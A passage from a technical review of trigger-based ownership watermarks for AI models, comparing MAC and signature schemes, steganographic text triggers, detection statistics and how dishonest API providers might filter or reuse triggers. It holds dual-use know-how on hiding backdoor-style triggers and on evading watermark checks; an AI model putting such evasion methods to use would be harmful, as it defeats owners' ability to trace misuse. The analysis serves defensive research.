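The processor time can still be substantial when a small model handles many images at once. In Palaniappan's fastest test, an L4 classified 38,932 images per second with ResNet-18, or one every 0.026 ms. To keep up, the server would need about 29 processor cores for ECDSA, 2.3 for FALCON and half a core for HMAC. The owner of such a service has good reason to avoid ECDSA if it runs at the speed Zhao and colleagues measured.

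ECDSA verification is unusually slow in the BranchWM table. The publisher Feisty Duck reports that OpenSSL, a standard cryptographic library, verified 6,566 ECDSA signatures per second on one machine, or one every 0.15 ms. That is five times as fast as in the BranchWM table, even with a 256-bit curve, which is much harder to break than a 163-bit one. In a 2026 comparison by the internet company Cloudflare, Ed25519, a modern elliptic-curve scheme, took about twice as long to verify as FALCON, whereas ECDSA took twelve times as long as FALCON in the BranchWM table. The gap between the schemes evidently depends heavily on the curve and the software.

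The difference between HMAC and SHA-512 is smaller than expected for short prompts. SHA-512 runs its compression function once for each block of the message. HMAC needs three more runs, two to process the key and one for the outer hash, so it should take four times as long on a one-sentence prompt that fits in a single block. A ratio of 1.20 would fit messages of about 15 blocks, or 1,900 characters, although fixed software overhead could produce it too. *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (Sönmez Turan and Brandão, 2024) describes how a server can save two of the extra runs by processing the key once and storing the intermediate results, which it must protect as carefully as the key.

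For long prompts the choice of scheme matters even less, because the signature schemes also hash the message. A prompt of 50,000 tokens has roughly 200,000 characters, and hashing it at a typical 500 megabytes per second takes about 0.4 ms under any of the schemes. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Sol took about 1.32 seconds to start answering a prompt of that length.

### How long the trigger becomes

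Length is a more serious constraint because the whole code must fit inside a query. The next table uses the 50,000-token vocabulary of the BranchWM example, where each raw-trigger token stores 15.61 bits. The sizes for Ed25519, UOV, SQIsign and ML-DSA-44 come from Cloudflare.

| Code | Bits | Tokens in a raw trigger | Hexadecimal characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC, first 128 bits | 128 | 9 | 32 |
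| ECDSA, 163-bit curve | 326 | 21 | 82 |
| HMAC-SHA512, full tag | 512 | 33 | 128 |
| Ed25519 | 512 | 33 | 128 |
| UOV | 768 | 50 | 192 |
| SQIsign | 1,184 | 76 | 296 |
| FALCON-512 | 5,520 | 354 | 1,380 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 19,360 | 1,241 | 4,840 |

Zhao and colleagues reject FALCON for text because its signatures are too long. The problem is worse when the code is hidden in readable sentences, because their method for this stores only one bit per token. A FALCON signature would need 5,520 tokens, or several pages of text, while a 128-bit tag would need a long paragraph.

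The full HMAC tag is longer than the ECDSA signature, so the MAC gives a shorter trigger only if the owner shortens the tag. This works because the detector recomputes the tag and can compare as many bits as the owner chooses. The owner can't shorten a signature this way because the verifier needs all of it to run its calculation.

The draft standard by Sönmez Turan and Brandão allows the owner to shorten the tag to its leftmost bits, provided the length stays the same for as long as the key is in use. The owner must also limit the number of failed checks and replace the key when the service reaches that limit. In their example, a 64-bit tag with an acceptable forgery risk of $2^{-40}$ allows $2^{24}$ failures, about 17 million. Every ordinary query counts as a failure, so at a billion queries a day the owner would have to change the key every 24 minutes. With a 128-bit tag and the same risk,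 the limit is $2^{88}$ failures, which would take about 850 trillion years to reach. An owner who wants to follow the standard should therefore choose 128 bits, even though 64 are enough to protect ordinary users from accidental triggers.

Quantum-resistant signatures can be shorter than FALCON's. UOV signatures take only 96 bytes. UOV's public key is 66,576 bytes, which is awkward for websites that send their key to every visitor, but a watermarked service would store the key once and never send it. In Cloudflare's comparison, verification takes about three and a half times as long as FALCON's, which is still a small fraction of a millisecond. UOV's security record is less settled, since attacks published since 2020 have forced its designers to increase its parameters. An owner who wants a signature and worries about quantum computers could reasonably consider UOV, but a shortened MAC tag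 is only one-sixth as long.

### Who can make triggers

An unkeyed hash has no key, so the owner would have to keep the function itself secret from everyone except the people who write and maintain the service. If the function leaked, the owner would have to design a new one.

If the owner adds a secret string $k$ to the prompt $M$ before hashing it, the hash becomes a MAC. The simplest version, $H(k \,\|\, M)$, isn't safe with SHA-512, because SHA-512 processes its input block by block and outputs the final running value. Someone who has the tag for $M$ can continue the calculation from that value and, without knowing $k$, obtain a valid tag for a longer message made of $M$, some padding and any text they choose. HMAC's outer hash prevents this. Leaving out the key would save only about 0.002 ms per query.

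With a MAC, anyone who can check a trigger can also make one, including an arbitrator who receives the key. Sönmez Turan and Brandão point out that a MAC convinces only the parties who share the key, whereas a signature can also convince outsiders. The owner can keep the key secret by giving the arbitrator ready-made triggers to send, but the arbitrator must then rely on the owner to explain why those queries are special.

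With a signature scheme, the owner can keep the signing key on an offline computer, so an intruder on the servers finds only the public key, which can't be used to create triggers. Zhao and colleagues think this protection isn't worth the overhead, because an attacker who can read the service's code can find the branch and delete it. Their argument holds for a thief who runs a private copy. But an employee could copy a MAC key and, without changing the service, plant triggers in customers' documents, which is impossible with only a public key.

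Even so, the owner should keep the public key private. A dishonest application provider who obtained it could pick out the owner's tests from its users' queries and treat them differently.

Another weakness of ECDSA is that anyone with one trigger can make a second for the same prompt. Its signatures are pairs of numbers $(r, s)$, and if $(r, s)$ is valid for a message, so is $(r, n - s)$, where $n$ is a public constant of the curve. ECDSA therefore lacks strong unforgeability, which the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues requires. This has little effect on a watermark unless the owner wants each trigger to work only once. The service then has to keep a record of the prompts it has accepted, because a query with the altered signature would not match a record of complete queries.

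For most owners who sell API access, a MAC with a 128-bit tag is the simplest choice. A signature makes more sense when many people or outside data centres can access the servers.

### A signature verifier beside ResNet-18

Ngo and colleagues chose signatures and tested them on image classifiers. They placed a verifier beside two ResNet-18 networks, one for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and one for the thousand classes of ImageNet. They used 100 random images of handwritten digits from MNIST as triggers and resized them to suit each network. They signed every image with Dilithium2, the scheme that became the standard ML-DSA-44.

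Each trigger also needed a secret label. Ngo and colleagues applied HMAC-SHA-256 to the bytes of the image, read the result as a number, and took the remainder after dividing by the number of classes. With ten classes, the label is the last decimal digit of that number. When the verifier receives a valid signature, it replaces the network's answer with this label.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
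| Accuracy on ordinary images, original network | 92.26% | 80.11% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images, with verifier | 92.26% | 80.11% |
| Secret labels returned without valid signatures | 14% | 0% |
| Secret labels returned with valid signatures | 100% | 100% |

The accuracies are identical, as expected, because the verifier doesn't change the network's weights. This shows that the software works as intended, but a few thousand test images are too few to detect a one-in-a-trillion fault, so the promise to customers still depends on the proof. The 14% match rate is consistent with chance. A network whose outputs are unrelated to the labels would match 10 of 100 on average, and 14 or more about one time in eight.

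An important limitation of the experiment is that the auditor supplies the signatures separately from the images. A Dilithium2 signature has 19,360 bits and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the image couldn't carry the signature at one bit per value. An owner who tests a suspect product can usually upload only an image, and a provider that relabels the model wouldn't forward an extra file. The results therefore show that the verifier works when it receives a signature, but not that the owner could deliver one through somebody else's product.

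It is also unclear how the verifier obtains the label. If the verifier computes the HMAC itself, the server needs the secret key, and the owner loses the main advantage of a signature. Ngo and colleagues' general design avoids this by including the label in the signed message, where the verifier can read it.

They also reversed the switch to control access, so that the service gives useful answers only to users with a valid key. Without one, accuracy fell to 9.91% on CIFAR-10 and 0.09% on ImageNet, about the level of random guessing.

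### Telling users apart

The same method can show which customer leaked a model. Ngo and colleagues simulated 100 users, each with their own copy. All the copies used the same 100 trigger images, but each had its own key and therefore its own list of secret labels. This takes much less storage than a separate set of images for every user.

Each copy matched every label on its own list. On other users' lists, copies matched an average of 10.04% of labels for CIFAR-10 and 0.10% for ImageNet. The highest match for any copy on another user's list was 23% for CIFAR-10 and 2% for ImageNet.

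Chance explains the 23% match. Pairing each of the 100 copies with the other 99 users' lists gives 9,900 mismatched pairs. The probability of at least 23 chance matches in 100 is about 0.011%, so about one pair should match that well. The gap between 23 and 100 leaves room for many more users. With a million users and ten classes, nine triggers would be enough to keep the chance of a complete match with anyone else's list below one in a thousand.

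However, a user who holds a copy of the model can delete the verifier, and Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods require black-box access. The idea suits an API better. The service already knows which account sends each query, so the owner could give every account its own label key. The owner could then use a rebranded product's answers to a few triggers to identify which customer's account it was using.

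### Where the 25.8-fold delay comes from

Ngo and colleagues also report that decoding a signature took up to 25.8 times as long as running the model. This was in a separate experiment, a backdoor attack in which they hid the signature inside the image. The worst case was a Dilithium2 signature in an ImageNet picture with ResNet-18 as the classifier. The relative delay was smaller with larger networks, which take longer to run.

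Slow bit-extraction software probably accounted for most of this time. The signature scheme itself is not slow, since ML-DSA-44 verification is faster than Ed25519 in Cloudflare's figures. If ResNet-18 took about 4 ms, as it did on the L4, a 25.8-fold delay would be roughly 100 ms, or 5 microseconds per signature bit, which is far longer than a processor needs to read a bit. Ngo and colleagues expect parallel decoding to help.

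The delay would still be a problem for a live service, because the detector has to decode every customer's image to check whether it is a trigger. If the service waited for the result before it answered, a customer who used to wait 4 ms would wait 100 ms. Owners should therefore time the whole detector, including the step that extracts the code.

### Hiding a tag in the pixels

Zhao and colleagues sketch an image version of BranchWM that uses a MAC and needs no extra file. A digital image stores each colour value as a number from 0 to 255. Changing a value by one makes no visible difference, so the owner can make it odd to represent 1 or even to represent 0.

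Suppose the first three values are 200, 13 and 96, and the tag begins 1, 1, 0. The owner changes 200 to 201, which is odd, and leaves the other two unchanged. To check an image, the detector reads the tag from the odd and even values, computes the tag again, and compares the two. The owner and detector must therefore compute the MAC only from parts of the image that stay the same when the owner adds the tag. One way is to round every value down to an even number first, which gives 200, 12 and 96 both before and after the tag is added.

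A 128-bit tag uses about 4% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image and changes about half of those. A 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image has 150,528 values, enough for any signature in the table above. Signature length is therefore much less of a problem for large images than for text.

However, the tag is fragile. If the application provider's software resizes uploads or saves them as JPEG files, it changes many values slightly, and the detector no longer finds a valid tag. In the attack by Ngo and colleagues, placing the code even one pixel away from the expected position stopped the backdoor from working. As with damaged text triggers, this affects only the owner's test.

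When the detector accepts an image, the service in this sketch replaces the predicted label with the last bit of the tag (class 0 or 1). This is weak evidence, because an unmarked classifier that chooses between two classes has a 50% chance of matching it. The bit is also visible in the image to anyone who knows where to look, so a cheat who suspects a test could copy it.

The owner can fix both problems with a single HMAC. SHA-512 produces 512 bits, and the image needs to carry only the first 128. The service can derive the label from the other 384, as Ngo and colleagues do with their HMAC. Those bits never leave the owner's systems, so someone who reads the tag can't predict the label.

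### How many triggers the owner needs

Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, explain why labels drawn with a key make the evidence easy to evaluate. If the key assigns each of $C$ labels with equal probability, an unrelated classifier matches the assigned label with probability $1/C$, even if it favors some labels. For example, a classifier that labels every strange image "frog" matches only when the key assigns "frog", which happens one time in ten on CIFAR-10.

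If the owner requires all $m$ triggers to match, an unrelated classifier passes with probability $C^{-m}$. The table shows how many triggers are needed to keep that probability at or below a chosen level.

| Chance that an unrelated classifier passes | One-bit answers | Ten labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 6 | 2 |
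| 1 in a trillion | 40 | 12 | 4 |

The first column also holds for a ten-class classifier that receives Zhao and colleagues' one-bit triggers. An answer of 0 or 1 matches half the time, and any other answer never matches, so the chance of a match is at most one half per trigger.

An owner who can't rely on every trigger arriving intact may want to accept fewer matches. The probability that an unrelated classifier reaches at least $M$ matches out of $m$ is

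$$p = \sum_{j=M}^{m} \binom{m}{j} \left(\frac{1}{C}\right)^{j} \left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)^{m-j}.$$

Poursiami and colleagues used this formula to test trained watermarks in classifiers that represent each class by a long vector. With 50 triggers and ten classes, $p$ falls below 1% at 11 matches and below 0.1% at 14. They checked the formula with 36,000 tests per dataset on models that did not contain the watermark being tested. On MNIST, 0.925% of the tests reached 11 matches, close to the predicted 0.935%.

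A threshold of 1% is too loose for an owner who investigates many products, because the test would wrongly flag one in every hundred unrelated services. One in a million is safer and remains practical even if resizing or compression destroys some of the tags. Suppose one trigger in five is damaged and gets an ordinary answer, which may still match by luck. With ten labels, the owner could send 20 triggers and require 11 matches. The test would then flag an unrelated classifier with probability $7 \times 10^{-7}$ and the marked service 99.9% of the time. With one-bit answers, the owner would need about 60 triggers and 49 matches, and the test would still miss the marked service about 1.5% of the time.

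These calculations require different images with independently drawn labels. Sending the same trigger 20 times adds no evidence, because a classifier that matches once by luck will usually give the same answer again.

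## Hiding triggers and evidence in readable text

A text trigger passes through the application provider's software before it reaches the owner's service, and a cheating provider has good reason to look for it. Zhao and colleagues describe how a provider can respond when it recognises a query as a test. If it has substituted a cheap model for the owner's model A, it can forward the query to A and return genuine evidence. If it is relabelling A, it can send the query to a cheap model, whose answer will contain no evidence, or query A and erase the evidence from the answer. The provider could refuse one odd query without arousing suspicion, but not every trigger.

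### Filters for odd queries and odd answers

Raw triggers look nothing like ordinary writing, so a provider can find them with a standard test called perplexity. It measures how badly a small language model predicts a text. For tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 40 means that each token surprised the model, on average, as much as a choice among 40 equally likely tokens would.

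*FPEdit* (2025) compared the perplexity of ordinary instructions with that of triggers from several earlier schemes. Two collections of ordinary instructions averaged 26 and 60, while the garbled triggers of three schemes averaged 1,813, 6,792 and 15,827. A BranchWM tag has even higher perplexity because its tokens are effectively random, and no model can average a perplexity below the vocabulary size on random tokens. With a 50,000-token vocabulary, a 12-token prompt with a perplexity of 40 followed by a 33-token tag would score about 7,500 or more. In a 2,000-token query, the same tag might raise the overall score only from 40 to 45, but a filter could still catch it by scoring short stretches separately. Writing the tag in hexadecimal doesn't hide it either, since a simple text search can find 128 hexadecimal characters in a row.

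Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested this kind of filter on other schemes. They used Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, to score real chatbot queries and 128 garbled triggers. The two groups' scores barely overlapped, so the filter could block all the triggers without making the service less useful. It also worked on a scheme that puts 32 garbled tokens in front of an ordinary question, a format that closely resembles a raw trigger. Newer work such as *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), which proposes a trained watermark, assumes that a thief may run such a filter.

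The problem is older than language-model watermarks. In 2023, Li, Wang and Zhu, in *Measure and Countermeasure of the Capsulation Attack*, wrapped an image classifier in a filter that changed the answer whenever it recognised a trigger. They trained the filter on equal numbers of triggers and ordinary images, and scored each watermark by how well it resisted:

$$\mathrm{CAS} = 2\,\big(1 - \max_f \mathrm{AUC}(f)\big).$$

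Here $\mathrm{AUC}(f)$ is the probability that filter $f$ ranks a random trigger as more suspicious than a random ordinary image. The score is 0 if some filter separates them perfectly and 1 if no filter does better than guessing. Li and colleagues tried only four types of filter, so their scores are upper limits that a better filter might lower. Noise, stamps, out-of-range pixels and faint hidden patterns all scored lower than their own design, which used ordinary training images as triggers and derived the secret labels from hashes. Their filters could not tell these triggers from normal queries.

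A fixed reply such as "I am model B from owner A!" is just as vulnerable. A relabelling provider can search every answer for the sentence and delete it, and a substituting provider that recognises a trigger can return the sentence without contacting A. Even a provider that doesn't know the sentence may notice that the reply is unrelated to the question, which Xu and colleagues also warn about. Nasery and colleagues recommend that owners use natural-looking queries and avoid checking for an exact memorised reply.

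### Writing the tag into sentences

Zhao and colleagues' concealed trigger stores the tag in the word choices of a readable text. It adapts the green-list watermark, but here the owner writes the marked text and sends it as a query. The procedure is:

1. Compute the tag of a prompt and write it as bits.
2. Let a language model continue the prompt by one token, chosen freely.
3. Hash the latest token, and use the result to shuffle the vocabulary and cut it into two halves, 0 and 1.
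4. Read the next bit of the tag, and let the model pick its next token from that half only.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the tag is finished.

Suppose the vocabulary has eight words, the free token is "A", and the tag begins 1, 0, 1. The table shows the next three tokens. Any word without a listed probability has probability zero.

| Latest word | Model's probabilities | Half 0 | Half 1 | Tag bit | Next word |
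|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | bird 0.6, cat 0.3, small 0.1 | A, bird, sang, outside | cat, small, sat, nearby | 1 | cat |
| cat | sat 0.8, sang 0.1, outside 0.1 | bird, cat, sat, nearby | A, small, sang, outside | 0 | sat |
| sat | outside 0.7, nearby 0.3 | A, cat, sang, outside | bird, small, sat, nearby | 1 | nearby |

In the first row, the tag rules out "bird", the model's most probable word. The probabilities of "cat" and "small" rise to 0.75 and 0.25, and the model draws "cat". In the other two rows, the chosen half contains only one possible word. The result, "A cat sat nearby", carries the bits 1, 0, 1.

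The detector starts from "A", recreates the halves, and finds "cat" in half 1. It then uses "cat" to recreate the next pair of halves, and so on. The detector doesn't need to run the language model, which matters because it has to check every customer's query. Shuffling 50,000 tokens 512 times per query would still be wasteful. A keyed hash of each pair of neighbouring tokens can instead supply the bit directly, and it divides the vocabulary almost evenly.

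The published pseudocode computes the halves from the latest token alone, but the explanation also mentions a secret embedding key. The owner should include that key in the computation, or anyone could recreate the halves. The detector's pseudocode also appears to start reading immediately after the prompt, which would turn the free token into an extra bit and shift the whole tag by one place. The detector should skip that token.

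A 512-bit tag takes 512 tokens plus the free one, or nearly 400 words. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the prompt describes a Boy Scout troop that has worked for weeks on a float. OPT-1.3B continues, "Then it was destroyed by an avalanche." In the next few sentences, a speaker mentions the avalanche twice more, and the troop sets out to help the families of the dead. The text is readable, but it is repetitive and contains no request. A stronger model would write better, and the owner can begin the prompt with a request, such as "Summarise this story", to give the query a purpose.

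Shortening the tag to 128 bits cuts the text to about 100 words and makes encoding errors less common. If errors accumulated at the rate that Yan and Murawaki found in 50-token texts from Llama-2-7b, about 58% of 513-token triggers would fail, compared with 20% of 129-token triggers. The owner can discard the failures in advance, as with raw triggers. The guarantee for ordinary users is unchanged, because the detector still checks the same tag.

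### What the forced words give away

Forcing half of the vocabulary on the model makes the text less natural whenever the two halves are unequal. Suppose one half holds 90% of the probability. The model would normally choose from it nine times in ten, but a random tag bit chooses it only half the time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference:

$$\frac12 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.9} + \frac12 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.74 \text{ bits}.$$

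This is the average evidence that one token of a trigger gives someone who knows both distributions. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds that the text is a trigger, so twenty tokens would typically multiply them by about 27,000.

| Probability in the larger half | Divergence per token (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.74 |
| 99% | 2.33 |

A provider without the embedding key doesn't know which words are in each half of the vocabulary, but can still notice the effect of the split. If one word has a 99% chance of coming next, a trigger will omit it about half the time, whatever the split. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) gives an example in which "coli" is almost certain to come next, so any other word looks wrong. The owner can make these omissions less noticeable by choosing prompts with many plausible continuations,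 such as the opening of a story.

The tag must also look random, which unforgeability does not guarantee. If a secure MAC is changed to append 128 zeros to every tag, the longer tags are still unforgeable, but the last 128 tokens of every trigger come from half 0. A provider that can compute the halves can see this pattern in a single trigger. If the halves are secret, a provider that has collected many triggers may still notice that some words never follow certain others in that part of the text. HMAC avoids this if it is pseudorandom, as the proof of unchanged performance already assumes, but a replacement that is only unforgeable might not conceal the trigger.

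### Preserving the model's own choices

Steganography, or hiding messages in innocent-looking material, can remove the distortion. A language model normally chooses a token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. If "bird" has probability 0.9 and "cat" has 0.1, a number below 0.9 gives "bird" and any other gives "cat". A distribution-preserving scheme takes this number from the secret message instead. If the message looks random, "bird" still appears nine times in ten, and the divergence is zero.

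The receiver runs the same model and uses the chosen word to infer the range the number fell in. Seeing "cat" reveals that the number was at least 0.9, which gives 3.3 bits. Seeing "bird" gives 0.15 bits. The average is 0.47 bits, the entropy of the choice, so more predictable choices carry less of the message on average. If a text averaged three bits of entropy per token, a 128-bit tag would need about 43 tokens.

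Yan and Murawaki treat the whole message as one number. In their example, a 16-bit message is the number 20,219, out of a range from 0 to 65,535. The first candidate token has probability 0.65, so it gets the lowest 65% of the range. The message falls there, so the model writes that token and divides that part of the range again for the next one. In this simple version, rounding to whole numbers makes the first token's actual probability 42,599/65,536, slightly more than 0.65, and such errors grow as the range shrinks. The simple version also reuses the same random number at every step, which can leave detectable patterns. To fix both problems, they shift the number by a fresh pseudorandom amount before each token, wrapping around at the end of the current range. They prove that the divergence is then zero at every step, and in their tests the method used almost all the available entropy.

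*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) describes other schemes with similar aims, including Meteor, whose security relies on cryptography, and Discop, which preserves the distribution exactly. With any of these schemes, BranchWM would need more computation for detection, because the detector needs the same token probabilities as the writer and so has to run a language model on every query. The owner's service already runs its own model on the query and could perhaps reuse those calculations. If it did, the triggers would stop working whenever the owner updated the model, and the provider's template or a small numerical difference between servers could also make detection fail.

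Even a perfect scheme only makes a trigger look like ordinary output from a language model, and real queries often come from people. Yan and Murawaki separate these two gaps in a formula. If $Q$ is the true source of ordinary queries, $L$ is the language model and $H$ is the same model when it hides a message, then

$$d(Q, H) \le d(Q, L) + d(L, H),$$

where $d$ measures how different two sources are. Steganography can reduce the second term to zero, but a provider can still exploit the first by looking for machine-written text.

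### Filtering out machine-written queries

Zhao and colleagues concede that good detectors will easily identify their triggers as machine-written. They argue that every detector has some false alarms, so a provider that used one to filter queries would lose many normal ones and seriously damage its business. They don't report how often detectors catch their triggers or wrongly flag normal queries.

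False alarms on human writing are now too rare to support this argument. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human and 200 machine-written texts, though a sample that small can't rule out a false alarm rate of about 1.5%. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 9,687 human texts. Pangram 4.1 wrongly flagged none of them and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one, while each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. At Gemini's rate, a provider that received a million human-written queries a day would wrongly flag about 100.

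Other results are less clear-cut. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also reports very low false alarm rates, but GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero gave different verdicts on 118 of 1,000 articles, 108 of which Pangram labeled AI and GPTZero labeled human. The texts in the study by Desai and colleagues also averaged 751 words, much longer than most questions to a chatbot. A provider can avoid much of this difficulty by ignoring short queries, since a hidden trigger with a 128-bit tag needs about 100 words.

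A better defence of Zhao and colleagues' claim is that many honest queries now contain machine-written text. The clearest case is coding agents, programs that let a model edit files and run commands, because their requests include the model's own earlier replies from the second turn onwards. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, captured the first requests of five such agents. In one from Claude Code, the user's sentence made up 0.03% of the text. The agent program supplied most of the rest, though people may have written much of it. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that the average prompt had grown from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, mainly because of programming. Neither study measured how much of the text was machine-written. A filter on whole requests would probably flag a large share of a coding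 product's traffic, but a chatbot provider can limit its check to what the user has just typed or pasted.

A provider that flags a query doesn't necessarily lose the customer. A substituting provider can forward the query to the genuine model A, which gives the customer a better answer than usual. If a fifth of all queries were machine-written, the provider would pay for A on about a fifth of its traffic and keep most of the savings from its fraud. A relabelling provider would send the same fifth to a cheaper model, which might disappoint some customers but would also save money. The drawback that Zhao and colleagues describe applies mainly to a provider that refuses suspicious queries.

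The cost of detection may deter a provider more. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. Having a frontier model read a query and explain who wrote it takes about as much compute as having it answer the query, so this filter could wipe out the savings from a cheap substitute. A provider could instead train its own small classifier. It wouldn't need any of the owner's triggers, because it could generate thousands of imitations with the published method and its own key. The classifier could learn to recognise the forced word choices, and might then distinguish triggers even from other machine-written text. Distribution-preserving steganography would keep the trigger hidden among other machine-written queries.

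Owners can also respond to detectors by generating many triggers, running them through several detectors, and keeping those that pass. If a detector catches 97% of triggers, about one in 33 will get through. Rewording a trigger would destroy its tag, although it often fools detectors. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), GPTZero recognised 94% of AI texts but only 52% after a tool had "humanised" them.

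An owner could also avoid machine-written text by writing long, unusual queries by hand and storing their hashes in the detector, much as Li and colleagues used ordinary images. No customer would send the same 100 words by chance. The guarantee would then depend on how unpredictable the queries are rather than on a MAC. The owner would also have to update the service to add more queries.

### Hiding the evidence in the answer

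To conceal the evidence, the model answers the trigger normally but slightly favors certain words. Zhao and colleagues adapted this method from MPAC, a watermark that Yoo, Ahn and Kwak introduced in *Advancing Beyond Identification* (2023). MPAC treats the hidden message as a row of digits. Before each new token, it uses the preceding tokens to choose a position at random and to divide the vocabulary into one list for each possible digit. It then raises the scores of the tokens on the list for the message's digit at that position. To read the message, a checker reconstructs the lists, counts each token as a vote for one digit at one position, and takes the digit with the most votes at each position.

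In their main experiments, Yoo and colleagues used four lists and a bonus $\delta$ of 2, which multiplies the odds of a favoured token by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. A favoured list that started with 25% of the probability would end up with 71%. The model can still choose another word if that word was much more likely to begin with, so the answer suffers less than if the choice were forced. BranchWM adds this bias only to the answers to triggers, and customers never receive those answers. A provider therefore can't learn the favoured words from ordinary answers. Nasery and colleagues used that method to remove a trained watermark that had leaked into ordinary answers.

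The ownership message needs to be short. The sentence in the simple version has 26 characters, or 208 bits, whereas Yoo and colleagues tested messages of up to 64 bits. They recovered 8-bit messages almost perfectly but made more errors with longer ones. An owner can use a short identification number instead. The owner knows which number to expect, so it can count how many tokens fall on the favoured lists. In a 200-token answer, an unmarked model would have about 50 such tokens, with a standard deviation of 6, so a count of 90 would be more than six standard deviations higher.

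Voting also helps the evidence survive editing. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) proposes rewording every answer with a second model to disguise which model wrote it, and a relabelling provider could do the same. Yoo and colleagues still recovered nearly 80% of the bits after GPT-3.5 paraphrased 500-token texts carrying 8-bit messages, compared with 50% for guessing. One reworded answer might prove little, but the owner can combine the counts from several triggers. *BiMark* (2025) describes a related watermark designed not to bias the model's word probabilities, which could make the evidence harder to notice.

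The published pseudocode for concealed evidence appears to contain an indexing error. Let $j$ be the number of bits of the ownership message that each token represents. The procedure takes a hash modulo $j$ as its starting position in the message, then reads $j$ bits from there. The starting position is therefore at most $j - 1$, so the procedure never reads beyond the first $2j - 1$ bits. For a 32-bit message with $j = 4$, it can start only at bits 0, 1, 2 or 3, so it covers the first seven bits and ignores the other 25.

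The number of word lists is also wrong. Four bits can represent 16 values, but the pseudocode makes only $\lceil 32/4 \rceil + 1 = 9$ lists, so seven of the values have no list. *XMark* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, which divides the message into blocks and chooses among all of them. The corrected procedure would be

$$\text{start} = j \cdot \big(\text{hash} \bmod \lceil |c|/j \rceil\big),$$

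with $2^j$ lists. In the example, it chooses one of eight blocks and favours one of 16 lists.

### Old evidence for new triggers

A provider that cannot forge evidence may try to reuse it. Suppose the provider once had access to A, recognised some triggers, and kept A's answers to them. Later it switches to a cheap model but still advertises A. When a new trigger arrives, the provider looks for an old one on a similar subject and returns the stored answer. If all evidence uses the same key, the owner will find the correct ownership message in that answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest two remedies.

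The first is to include the time in the ownership message, so that the owner can reject old evidence. A date without the year takes nine bits, which is a lot for a short message, and the provider can still reuse an answer from the same day. The second is to derive the evidence key from the tag in the trigger. The pseudocode already does this by computing a second MAC of the tag and using it to choose the word lists. Different triggers have different lists, so a stored answer to one trigger matches the lists for another only about as often as unmarked text would.

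Deriving the key is the better remedy, because it takes up no space in the message and works immediately. The provider can still return a stored answer to a repeated trigger, so the owner should never send the same trigger twice. Neither remedy helps if the provider still has access to A, since the provider can forward each trigger it recognises to A and return fresh evidence.

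## What a trigger's answer proves about a suspect service

If a product answers a fresh trigger with valid evidence, the query must have reached the owner's service, because nobody without the key could have recognised the trigger or composed the reply. This doesn't show that the provider did anything wrong, because a provider that buys access to model A and says so will return the same evidence. To prove relabelling, the owner also needs a record of what the provider told its users, such as a dated copy of the page that presents the model as the provider's own.

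An answer without evidence can have several causes.

| What happened to the trigger | Evidence in the answer? |
|---|---|
| It reached A unchanged | Yes |
| It reached A, but the provider's software had altered it | No |
| It reached A, but the provider erased the evidence | No |
| The provider recognised it and sent it to another model | No |
| The product uses another model for every query | No |
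| The product normally uses another model, but the provider recognised the trigger and forwarded it to A | Yes |

An owner who suspects relabelling looks for the trigger's expected answer, while one who suspects substitution looks for its absence, which a broken trigger can also cause. Even if the model was substituted, a reseller like those in the shadow API audit may have done it after the provider paid for A in good faith. Getting the expected answer doesn't clear the provider either, as the last row shows.

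### How much weaker silence is

A likelihood ratio measures the difference. It is how many times more probable a result is if the accusation is true than if it is false. Suppose 80% of triggers arrive intact, and an unrelated model produces apparent evidence once in a billion tries. If the accusation is relabelling, evidence appears with probability 0.8 when the accusation is true, so a single answer containing it multiplies the odds of the accusation by 800 million. If the accusation is substitution, the result that supports it is a lack of evidence. This is almost certain if the product runs another model and has probability 0.2 if it runs A, so one trigger that produces no evidence multiplies the odds by only about 5.

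Ten silent triggers would multiply them by $5^{10}$, or about ten million, if the failures were independent. They usually aren't, because a template that breaks one trigger will break the others too. If one honest provider in ten uses such a template, then

$$\Pr[\text{ten silences} \mid \text{honest}] = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^{10} \approx 0.1.$$

The ten silences together multiply the odds by about 10, and a thousand more triggers would add almost nothing.

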